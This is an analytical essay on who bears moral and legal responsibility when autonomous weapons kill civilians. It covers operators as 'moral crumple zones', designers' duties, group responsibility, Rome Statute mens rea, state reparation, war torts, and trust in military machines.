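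Even as a scheme of accountability, the proposal needs an army that enforces it. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind*, raises this problem for a similar proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who call accepting responsibility for unpredictable outcomes a "moral gambit" and would allow it only for non-lethal weapons. His main example is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to prevent an attack by Islamic State. It admitted a "tragic mistake" in September and announced in December that it would punish nobody. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which attributed the lack of prosecutions to the structure of American military justice. Investigators relied heavily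 on soldiers' own accounts, and commanders decided whether a case went to trial, even when it might call their own judgement into question.

Chomanski then worries that commanders might become too cautious if an army did enforce the promise. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration are blamed for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a useful one. In the early 1980s, a review team there was ready to approve genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Similarly, a commander might not use an autonomous weapon even where it would have saved civilians.

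His evidence for leniency concerns the kind of organisation that will use these weapons. His evidence for excessive caution comes from a drug regulator and from United Nations peacekeepers, who now usually may use lethal force to protect civilians but hardly ever do. Leniency therefore seems the more pressing worry for national armies. Leniency also has little to do with autonomy, since people made the decisions that led to the Kabul strike.

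### Operators and the moral crumple zone

The operator is often the last person who could have stopped an attack, and operators can be plainly at fault. But being close to the harm also makes them easy to blame. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of civilian harm caused by military teams of humans and machines, uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame for the failure of a whole system, which protects everyone else involved.

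Designers usually give the machine the routine work and leave the person to step in when something goes wrong, sometimes with too little time to do it. If the person fails to do so, that failure looks like the most obvious cause afterwards, according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023). Certification can also shift blame to the operator. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) repeats Elish's point that in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way the certification process recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. The same article finds this pattern in accounts of Chernobyl, and warns that keeping a human in the loop of an AI system can shift liability to users while the provider disclaims responsibility for any later harm.

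The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona shows that the idea does not automatically clear the operator. The safety driver in the Uber test car had been negligent, and she pleaded guilty. But *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* points out that she alone was held criminally liable and that prosecutors did not charge the company, although the engineering failures were well documented. She took the blame for other people's failures as well as her own. *Bad, mad, and cooked* gives a military example, the American air attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The armed forces punished some personnel, but nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems that had led to the attack.

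A fair judgment of an operator depends on what he could see, what authority he had and how many seconds he had to use it. An operator whose screen showed children in a courtyard and who had time to press "abort" has little ground to object to being blamed. A supervisor who lacked the time or information to intervene mostly gave the army formal human approval for what the machine did. Keeping a person in the loop can therefore increase the number of people who can be blamed without doing much to prevent harm.

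The problem also remains when there is no operator. In the July strike, the launch crew were the people nearest to the harm, and they would be the easiest choice if Russia ever disciplined anyone for it.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper about people who work with drone swarms in emergencies, cites research on remote drone operators, who can feel "tragic remorse" even when nobody broke a procedure or assigned them any responsibility. This contradicts some writers' hope that distance and automation will at least spare operators from guilt. Such remorse does not prove that operators are to blame. The head of the rescue team might feel it too, and might be right to feel something more than a bystander would. But an institution still has obligations to its operators after it formally clears them.

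### Designers and the firms that employ them

Developers make many of their decisions in an office, with time to think and test, which is a good reason to look at their responsibility before that of a crew under fire. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard argues that if an autonomous weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it can bear responsibility itself and may also have rights. If it is not, it carries out decisions that people built into it. Responsibility then falls on the programmers and the people who put it to use, to the extent that they knew or should have known what they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. If none of them could have foreseen the harm, he considers it a genuine accident, no more troubling than any other unforeseeable equipment failure. He would judge a weapon's software as one would judge an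 institution, because he sees no moral difference between a decision procedure run on a computer and one carried out by an office full of workers.

The choice he offers leaves out agents that cannot bear responsibility. A dog, for example, has interests and makes decisions, but it cannot answer for a bite. Himmelreich thinks autonomous weapons are minimal agents, able to form intentions and act on them but not to bear responsibility. For present weapons, however, this hardly matters, because on both views we still have to ask which people are responsible. A reader who commented on Robillard's post raises a more practical objection. When developers train a system to learn and other people then authorise it to fire, any one person's work is only weakly connected to a particular death. Somebody may be responsible in principle, but no investigator could say who or how much. Robillard can reply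 that ordinary investigations face this difficulty too. He worries that talk of a responsibility gap encourages developers to stop examining what they did.

In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, two Australian academics, Galliott and Forge (2021), debate how far a designer's responsibility extends. John Forge distinguishes three kinds of purpose an artefact can have. Its primary purpose is what its designer made it to do. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one, as when the threat of a rifle stops a fight. A secondary purpose is accidental, such as using the barrel to hold a flower. Forge argues that weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill, so their designers are always responsible for providing a means of killing. However, they are responsible for a particular death only if they had reason to believe that the weapon would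 be used in that conflict. On this account, Paul Mauser is not responsible for the murders of at least a million people in the Soviet Union, which German units later committed using his firm's 1898 carbine.

Forge concludes that nobody should design weapons at all, because a designer can never have good reason to believe that every future use will be just. He thinks building T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion was justified, but a design outlasts the war that justified it, and Soviet forces later used T-34s to suppress the uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956.

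Jai Galliott, who has worked for armed forces, agrees that designers share responsibility but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that engineers at responsible companies are in the best position to anticipate harm, and that if they withdraw, a less scrupulous manufacturer may take over the work. He wants them to build safeguards into the weapon, such as software that recognises a Red Cross symbol and aborts the strike, or that stores the locations of schools and hospitals. He also objects that Forge's reasoning would apply to cars, since they kill people too. Forge has a good answer, which is that cars are not made for killing.

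The two men disagree mainly about whether anyone has a duty to prevent harm. Forge thinks it is wrong to cause harm without justification but not blameworthy to fail to prevent it, so an engineer who refuses to work on a weapon is not to blame for what happens next. Galliott thinks people with the skill to make a weapon safer can be at fault for refusing. Forge forbids a great deal but gives surprisingly little weight to the consequences of obeying him. Galliott's argument depends on whether the engineer's safeguards stay in place. An engineer who adds a Red Cross detector cannot stop the customer from switching it off, and the promise of safeguards may help to sell a weapon that would otherwise have met more resistance. His argument is strongest when the buyer would get the weapon anyway and has agreed to keep the safeguards.

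Individual engineers also have limited power over what their employer sells. In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, published in October by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Khotcholava (2026) stresses that companies make the choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. UNIDIR is working with the UN human rights office on a *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, which is to cover design, data, testing and support after delivery. Listed contributors include Microsoft and Hitachi America, and others have asked not to be listed. The framework will be voluntary, and companies can contribute to it without committing to anything.

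Voluntary guidance can still affect blame. Once an industry has written down what careful testing looks like, a firm that skips that testing can no longer claim that nobody knew what care required. The danger is that firms will write a standard they already meet. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) discusses how governments can consult companies on military AI without letting them take over the process. There is also little reason to expect whoever wrote the Molniya's software to follow voluntary guidance.

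### Groups that decide what no member decided

So many people contribute to a weapon that each may have done only a little. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, and one response is to hold the organisation itself responsible. An army or a company gathers information, makes decisions under rules and can change those rules, and it continues to exist when its staff move on. It can also reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose that a brigade's rules allow a strike only if the target is military and the weapon is reliable enough to use near civilians, and that three officers vote on each condition:

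| Officer | Is the target military? | Is the weapon reliable enough? | Does this officer think the strike should go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the brigade strikes, although two of its three officers think it should not. Knowledge can also be divided among a brigade's members. If one office holds the crash statistics for a drone and another holds the map of apartment buildings, the brigade has the information it needs to recognize the danger, even if no individual in it does. On this view, the brigade is at fault because it could have known better, but its procedures did not bring that information together.

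Critics worry that blaming the group lets every individual escape blame. The Kabul strike lends this worry some support, because the Pentagon admitted the mistake as an institution and no individual was penalised for it. Punishing a group also raises the question of who suffers. Champagne and Tonkens observe that fining a corporation works only because it hurts people who have a stake in it, and a fine on a defence ministry would fall on taxpayers.

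But blaming a group does not require excusing its members, because blame is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. If two men together push an occupied car off a cliff, each is a murderer. In the voting example, officers B and C could have objected when they saw the result, and someone senior chose a voting rule that could produce it. Group responsibility is most useful where these individual faults are small and the harm is large. It gives the victims someone to claim against and gives the organisation a reason to change its procedures. If investigators blame the group without asking who wrote its procedures, they do excuse its members, as the critics say.

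*Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* suggests creating oversight bodies that would take responsibility for what AI systems contribute to decisions about going to war. This resembles the blank cheque, but unlike a lone signatory, a standing body could inspect the systems and refuse to approve them, so it would be to blame for its own failure if it did that job badly. Keeping better records is a more modest remedy. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, warns against confusing traceability with accountability. An officer whose approval of a launch is perfectly logged, along with the version of the software on board, may still never have to explain the decision to anyone.

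### Whom the responsible person answers to

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks much of this discussion has lost sight of what responsibility is. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs on 28 September 2026, she traces the word to Latin terms for pledging something in return. On her account, being responsible means answering to somebody, so responsibility is a relation between people, and it requires those who use force to see the people it affects as human beings rather than data points. She argues that work on "responsible AI" concentrates on making systems comply with the law, and that something lawful may still be unethical. She would ask whether current policies are likely to lead to a more violent future. In an earlier essay, *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she wrote more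 sharply that ethics had "taken a leave of absence" from a military environment saturated with technology.

The history of a word cannot settle what people owe each other, and Schwarz's account is little help in dividing blame between an officer and a programmer. Her standard, like Sparrow's appeal to respect, would also condemn a great deal of ordinary warfare. But she raises the question of whom a commander must answer to, which the other accounts tend to leave out. Himmelreich says that a commander must answer for a risk, but a general who explains himself only to a closed board of other generals has not answered to the families. Schwarz's question about future violence also applies to people whom a search for culprits would never reach, such as the officials who decide to buy weapons that make attacks cheaper and more frequent.

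### The July strike along the chain

The table applies these arguments to the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. It assumes the Ukrainian investigators' account is correct. No Russian account of the planning is public, so what each party knew is partly inference.

| Who | What they probably knew | What they could have prevented | Where the arguments lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who ordered the launch | The target was in a city and nobody could recall the drones. The officer may not have known how often they crashed. | The whole attack, by choosing another target or weapon | Answerable for the risk, because the order created it, and to blame if the risk was unreasonable, as it seems to have been. A promise made in advance would add a duty to accept sanctions but no extra guilt. |
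| Launch crew | Where the drones were going, and possibly little about the software | The launch of their own drones, if they were able to refuse; nothing afterwards | To blame only as far as they understood the danger and could object. They are the likeliest to absorb blame that belongs higher up. |
| Developers of the guidance software | The drones were for use in this war. They should have known how reliably the drones cleared obstacles. | Perhaps the collision, by testing more or by warning the brigade | Responsible for more than supplying a weapon, because they knew which war it was for. More to blame if they left out a safeguard they could easily have added. |
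| Nvidia and the resellers | Nvidia knew that resellers stock the module widely. A reseller may have known more about the buyer. | Some of the supply, though a determined buyer might have found another source | Killing is not what the module is for, so its designers are not responsible for these deaths. A reseller who knew the buyer's plans would be. |
| Brigade and defence ministry | Between them, probably both the drone's failure rate and the layout of the city | The attack, through rules on targets, testing and approval | Responsible as a group if their procedures let the strike through. They owe the families an explanation whoever else is to blame. |

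Because the deaths came from a flying error, the most important missing fact is whether anyone compared the drone's flight path with the height of the buildings along it. If the developers warned the brigade that Molniyas tend to fly too low, most of the blame for the collision falls on the officer who launched the drone anyway. If the developers hid test results, much of the blame falls on them. If nobody had the job of checking, whoever organised the work that way also shares the blame. In every case, the officer would still have to explain the choice of target.

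## What criminal law, state responsibility and civil claims can reach

A duty to explain a killing means little if nobody can enforce it. When an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, prosecutors can charge individuals, another state can demand reparation from the state that used the weapon, and the victims' families can try to sue for damages. All three depend on proof, which is hardest to find when the weapon was out of contact with its operators.

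In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a drone to find and destroy rocket launchers in a valley where the enemy jams all radio signals. The drone loses its link, as the commander expected. It then attacks a bus and kills the passengers, and no video or log survives.

### Intent and knowledge

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Under article 30, a person is guilty only if they committed the elements of the crime "with intent and knowledge", unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under this wording, being aware that a consequence might occur does not seem to be enough.

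Other courts have been less strict. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof explains in *War Torts* (2016) that war crimes require "wilful" action, which tribunals have usually taken to include recklessness. A reckless person accepts that a result may happen without being certain that it will. Ordinary negligence, the failure to take precautions against a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen, is not enough for a war crime. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, cites a 2008 ICC decision for an even stricter rule, which requires direct intent for war crimes in the conduct of hostilities.

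The result for the bus depends on which standard the court applies and on what the commander knew:

| What the commander knew | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only vehicles in the valley were buses, and the commander wanted them destroyed | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| The drone would attack any large vehicle, and full buses used the road every hour | Probably guilty, unless the court requires direct intent | Guilty | Guilty |
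| In tests the drone had mistaken one bus in 20 for a launcher, and a bus might pass | Not guilty | Guilty if the risk was unreasonable | Guilty if the risk was unreasonable |
| Nothing about the tests, because the commander never asked | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
| The drone had passed demanding tests, and the road appeared to be closed to civilians | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

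Crootof is concerned with the last two rows, where nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She argues that a criminal court cannot and should not convict anyone in such cases. The jamming destroys the evidence of what the drone saw, but test reports, orders and intelligence about traffic on the road may still show what the commander knew before the launch.

A prosecutor also has to show that the attack was the commander's own act. On its law and policy blog, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discusses an automatic defence system on a military vehicle that malfunctions and fires into a group of civilians. At first sight, the officer who switched it on is easier to connect to the deaths than a superior is to a soldier's crime, because switching it on led the weapon to fire. But Bo reports that another lawyer, Paola Gaeta, doubts whether an attack caused by an AI failure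 counts as the user's act. The ICRC's reasoning is convincing for a system that reacts within moments to an incoming missile, but Gaeta's doubt has more force for a drone that searches a valley for an hour before it picks a target.

### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Superiors can be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, which codifies command responsibility, a military commander is liable for the crimes of forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. An autonomous drone may seem to be one of those forces because it carries out orders and makes choices.

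Crootof gives three reasons why command responsibility does not work for machines. First, a superior is liable only for a crime that a subordinate committed, and a machine cannot commit a war crime because it cannot act wilfully. Second, the superior must have effective control, which includes the power to punish, and nobody can punish a drone. Third, the superior must have had some reason to know that the crime was coming. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", and it is unclear what would count as alarming information about a machine. If a drone attacks an ambulance, for example, it is unclear whether its commander is on notice about that drone only or about every drone with the same software.

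The second answer seems better. One soldier's crime reveals little about the rest of the platoon, but drones with identical software are likely to fail in the same way under the same conditions. The "should have known" test in article 28 is also easier to meet than the Yugoslav tribunal's. So the problem of knowledge may be manageable, but the other two problems remain. In the valley, the commander had no control after the link failed.

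Command responsibility still applies among people when the drone is simply a weapon one of them uses. If a captain's reckless launch of a drone is itself a war crime, a colonel who knew of the captain's habits and did nothing is liable in the ordinary way.

The law also has doctrines for people who commit crimes through others. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) summarises a survey of them by the legal scholar Neha Jain. In Danaher's example, a woman mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent, so common-law courts hold her responsible under the doctrine of "innocent agency". German law has a related doctrine for someone who dominates another person by coercing them, exploiting a mistake or controlling an organisation. The ICC has accepted that the Rome Statute covers crimes committed through an organisation.

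These doctrines would fit a commander who deliberately used a drone to kill civilians, but a prosecutor hardly needs them in that case, because the commander would be equally guilty if the weapon were a rifle. They do not help with the lower rows of the table, because they also require intent or knowledge. Jain distinguishes robots that act for their own reasons from robots, like current weapons, whose behaviour merely depends on sensor data and probabilistic reasoning. Doctrines designed for human agents suit the first kind much better. For current weapons, the main question is how much risk the commander recognised.

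### If recklessness or negligence were enough

A recklessness standard would mainly change the third row, where the commander knew about the errors and launched anyway. The standard would also make it easier to prosecute whoever planned the July strike in Zaporizhzhia, if that person knew the drones often flew too low.

Danaher points out two ambiguities in the test for recklessness. The first is whether the commander must personally have regarded the risk as substantial or whether a court can decide that for him. A one-in-20 chance of attacking a bus may seem normal to an officer and appalling to a judge. The second is whether he must have foreseen the particular kind of harm that occurred or only that some civilians might die. If the court can decide whether the risk was substantial, and he need only have foreseen that some civilians might die, almost any commander who used an unreliable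 weapon near civilians would be reckless.

Another worry is that a reckless officer would be guilty of the same crime as one who massacred civilians deliberately. Jens David Ohlin, whose *The Combatant's Stance* (2016) examines when commanders are criminally responsible for autonomous weapons, suggests a graded set of offences. That is sensible, and national criminal law already makes a similar distinction between murder and manslaughter.

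Crootof opposes going further and punishing negligence. The law of war permits some unintended civilian deaths if they are not excessive relative to the military gain. She fears that if negligence were a crime, every commander would be a war criminal, and prosecutors would either choose defendants for political reasons or bring no cases at all. Her claim about commanders is exaggerated, because negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and even a careful army will have many accidents. American military law already makes some negligent killings a crime, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. She argues more convincingly that it would be hard to justify punishing carelessness with an autonomous weapon but not the same carelessness with artillery.

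Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions, because people who supervise machines mostly do wrong by failing to intervene. That would not help in the bus case, because nobody could have intervened. All of this is untested. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

### Duties before the launch

The duties that matter most for a weapon its operators cannot contact are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack they expect to cause excessive civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

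Article 57 covers the commander's choice of a weapon that would leave everyone unable to see what it was attacking, as well as the duty to cancel an attack. Nobody could cancel the attack on the bus, and the commander's lawyer could argue that there was no breach because nothing ever became apparent to any person. But choosing the drone was probably a breach if waiting for a reconnaissance aircraft to locate a launcher would have worked as well. The commander has a much stronger defence if the launchers were about to fire on a town and no other weapon could get through the jamming.

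Verification is a separate problem because, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes, developers train the software on what a category of target looks like but never show it the actual object it will attack. Before launch, the commander can verify that rocket launchers are military and that the software usually recognises them, but not that the next large vehicle on the road is a rocket launcher.

Article 36 applies earlier still, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". According to Crootof, customary law imposes a duty to review new weapons even on states that have not joined the protocol. A reviewer of the drone would have to ask how it performs in unfamiliar terrain after losing its link. This is hard to answer because, as Bo points out, an accuracy rate describes only the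 sample used to measure it. States have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful, and Bo asks whether 50 per cent would be enough, or 70. Another weakness is that the state reviews its own weapons. Heller (2025) is much more hopeful than Bo about autonomous weapons, but agrees in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that states must not leave the review to the companies selling the technology.

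A breach of either article makes the state responsible, but it is not automatically a crime. Gaeta suggests, however, that reviewers who seriously neglect article 36 could be criminally responsible.

### The state that used the weapon

International law holds a state responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. In war, attribution is usually easier to establish than breach. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. If the crew that tested drones near Bakhmut gave the drones authority it did not have itself, Ukraine would still be responsible for any resulting breach.

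A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, because the test compares what the state did with what it was obliged to do, regardless of anyone's state of mind. Crootof thinks an autonomous weapon's actions belong to the state that fields it, whether one compares the weapon to a rifle or to a soldier. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) reaches the same conclusion on the ground that the commander's decision to authorise the weapon is already an act of the state. The article proposes treating a future weapon that could change its own rules of operation as an agent of the state, much like a state organ, but current weapons do not seem to need this treatment.

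A state responsible for a wrongful act must make full reparation. It should restore the earlier situation if it can, pay compensation for what it cannot restore, and offer an apology or acknowledgement for harm that money does not repair. The state that sent the drone into the valley could owe reparation for a poor weapons review or careless planning even if a criminal court acquitted the commander.

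But somebody has to prove a breach. If the state's planners took every feasible precaution and the drone still attacked the bus, the state may have broken no rule. Hathaway and Squires (2026) write in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that states then often owe the innocent civilians they kill "nothing at all". They add that civilians often receive no compensation even when the state has acted unlawfully. The jamming makes a breach harder to prove, because the most useful evidence about the planning is in the files of the state that has most to lose by releasing it.

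There may also be no court to hear the case. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states consent. By Crootof's count in 2016, 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted the court's jurisdiction in general, but China, France, Russia and the United States had not. The claim usually belongs to the victims' government, which may have political reasons not to bring it.

Her example of what can happen instead is Iran Air flight 655. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board, 66 of them children. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system had labelled the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised the attack despite data suggesting that the plane was no threat. Iran sued, the United States contested the court's jurisdiction, and the two governments settled in 1996, eight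 years after the attack, with $61.8 million going to the victims' families. The families received this money because their government pursued the case, but the United States never admitted fault and the navy never publicly punished anyone.

### Suing the government or the manufacturer

Victims who don't want to depend on their government can try suing in a national court. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows some suits against the federal government, but its combatant-activities exception bars claims that arise from combat in wartime. If the drone in the valley was American, the families could not sue the armed forces for the attack.

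They could sue the company that made it. Companies have a government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the dangers. But if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer still has to follow state law on making it safe.

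In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the US Supreme Court limited contractors' use of this protection. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The army's investigation found that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber, who had used the company's tools to build his bomb. A lower court ruled that federal law barred Hencely's suit, even if Fluor had disobeyed the military, because the suit arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained of.

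Neither case concerned an autonomous weapon, but together they suggest when a company that supplies one might be liable. A contract that requires software to recognise 95 per cent of rocket launchers, without specifying how, resembles the order for the air conditioner, and the company might be liable for careless training or testing. It would have a better defence if the military had approved the training data and the known error rate. It would also be well protected if the software worked as agreed and the mistake was to send it into the valley. Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, so a jury might have to judge wartime decisions. A drone manufacturer would have the same incentive, since it could argue that the commander flew the drone in conditions it wasn't designed for.

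Foreign civilians are in a weaker position than Hencely, an American soldier who sued in an American court. The Alien Tort Statute lets foreigners bring some claims over violations of international law, but the Supreme Court has held that it is presumed not to cover wrongs outside the country unless the claims sufficiently "touch and concern" the United States. *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who said the military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but a victim wrongly targeted by the weapon has "no real legal recourse". That is still broadly right. The United States does make voluntary payments, which came to about $32 million for civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and spring 2007, but families have no legal right to them.

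### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. Crootof proposes recognising "war torts" alongside war crimes. In her 2016 version, a war tort is a serious violation of humanitarian law for which a state has to pay, whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. For autonomous weapons, she would make states strictly liable, meaning they would pay even if they took every care.

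Courts already apply strict liability to some dangerous activities. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. If liability depended on negligence, a state could escape it by meeting the standard of care, even if it had no good reason to use the weapon. Strict liability gives the state a reason to use the weapon both more carefully and less often. Crootof would let the state defend itself by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk. She also suggests a special tribunal, with independent lawyers who could sue on behalf of victims when governments will not.

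This would be a great improvement for the families in the bus case, who would not need to know what the drone detected or what the commander had read. They would still need to show whose drone it was, which can be hard if the wreckage carries no markings and each army blames the other. The 2016 definition also still requires a violation of humanitarian law, and a well-planned attack that goes wrong may not be one. In a later article also titled *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) widened the proposal so that states would also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts. That version would cover the families in every row of the table.

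The main obstacle is that states would have to agree to it. Crootof argues that they might welcome a way to pay without admitting to a crime, and the American settlement with Iran gives this some support. But a government that pays voluntarily decides whom to pay and how much, and would lose that power under her scheme. States have been more willing to support special bodies for particular wars. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) cites the claims commission then proposed for Ukraine, and objects that such bodies tend to help victims whose cause is politically popular.

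### Whether existing law is enough

The best-known defence of existing law is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) by Michael Schmitt, who headed the international law department at the US Naval War College. It replied to *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots". Schmitt argued that the report blurred the difference between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and unlawful uses of lawful weapons. In his view, autonomous weapons need no special ban merely because somebody could use them unlawfully, and those who deploy them remain responsible for assessing precautions and for the consequences.

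Castellanos-Jankiewicz replied in November 2026 that this fails when a weapon is out of contact, because human control is then an illusion. He also argues that humanitarian law is based on the assumption that each attack comes from a separate decision, but in a swarm the choice of target may come from many machines exchanging data. He wants new rules that impose enforceable duties on states and make manufacturers liable.

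Schmitt makes the stronger case about what the rules are. The commander in the valley had duties under article 57 and knew that the link would fail. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right that a legal system based on individual intent will miss many such deaths, but neither article 57 nor state responsibility requires intent. He is more convincing on enforcement. A duty to verify a target has little effect if only the people who launched the drone know whether anyone verified it. More rules of the same kind would not solve this. Requiring armies to keep test results and launch orders and show them to an outside investigator would help. So would strict liability, which would make much of that evidence unnecessary.

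### The comparison with human mistakes

The law does not punish every mistake by a human soldier. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, uses this against the claim that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. A soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller concludes that an accountability gap is concerning only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expects machines to eventually misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, which would make the gap smaller.

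In her reply, Bo questions whether anyone can make this comparison. There are few statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, and in practice armies combine people and machines, so that one error leads to another. She cites a +972 Magazine report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. A source told the magazine that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. It would be hard to say whether a wrongful death there resulted from human or machine error. Bo also denies that the existing gap is inevitable. She thinks armies too often call failures of a whole system "mistakes", which lets everybody involved believe that someone else was to blame.

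Heller answers that psychologists have studied human error under pressure in detail and that extensive statistics exist on how accurately soldiers shoot. He also argues that soldiers usually apply the law by looking for visible signs, such as uniforms, raised hands or a white flag, which machines could learn to recognise. Above all, he finds it ethically problematic to reject the comparison outright, because that means rejecting autonomous weapons even if they would kill fewer civilians.

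Heller is right about that last point, but it concerns whether to use the weapons. Fewer errors would not settle whether anyone can be held to account afterwards. A court can question a soldier who attacked a bus and decide whether his belief was honest, but it cannot question the drone, and in the valley it would have no recording either. Bo's point about systems is therefore more useful to investigators, who can still ask who tested the drone, who approved it and who chose the valley.

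Heller's own standard is also strict. He would permit an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state that wants to use it proves that it would comply with humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers would. He thinks machines may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense urban areas. For a valley where signals are jammed, a state could offer little more than test results as proof.

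## What it means to trust a weapon or an artificial teammate

When an army issues soldiers an autonomous weapon, most of their evidence about how it will behave comes from test results. The results show how often it acted correctly on a range, and a soldier about to advance behind it has to decide whether to risk his life on it doing so again. People call this trusting the weapon. They also say he trusts the soldier beside him, but the two kinds of trust rest on different evidence and fail in different ways.

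### Relying on a thing and trusting a person

The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the difference between relying on someone and trusting them with Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had slept in, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to be their clock. They relied on him without trusting him in the fuller sense, which includes expecting someone to take one's interests seriously. A soldier likewise relies on a rifle, which cannot betray him even if it jams and he is killed as a result.

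Common definitions of trust blur the distinction between trust and reliance. *Principles into Practice* quotes one from psychology that treats trust as accepting vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's "intentions or behaviour". The word "or" means the definition can apply to machines, since they have behaviour. *Trust in AI*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, goes further. It defines trust as having certain expectations of an AI's behaviour, without reference to intention or morality, which is close to reliance. This usage is harmless unless someone draws conclusions from it that hold only for people, for example that a machine that has done well at one task will try to do right at another.

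Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish two kinds of trust, which they call "thin" and "thick" in the slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. Thin trust depends only on how predictable and reliable something is, so any artefact can earn it. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) repeats their example of a driver who trusts a car to start in the morning without knowing how it works. Thick trust depends on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment, but they need thick trust in one another because they keep facing situations in battle that their training didn't cover. A soldier who knows that her sergeant would never abandon a wounded comrade can predict that he will come back for her, even if he has never had to do it.

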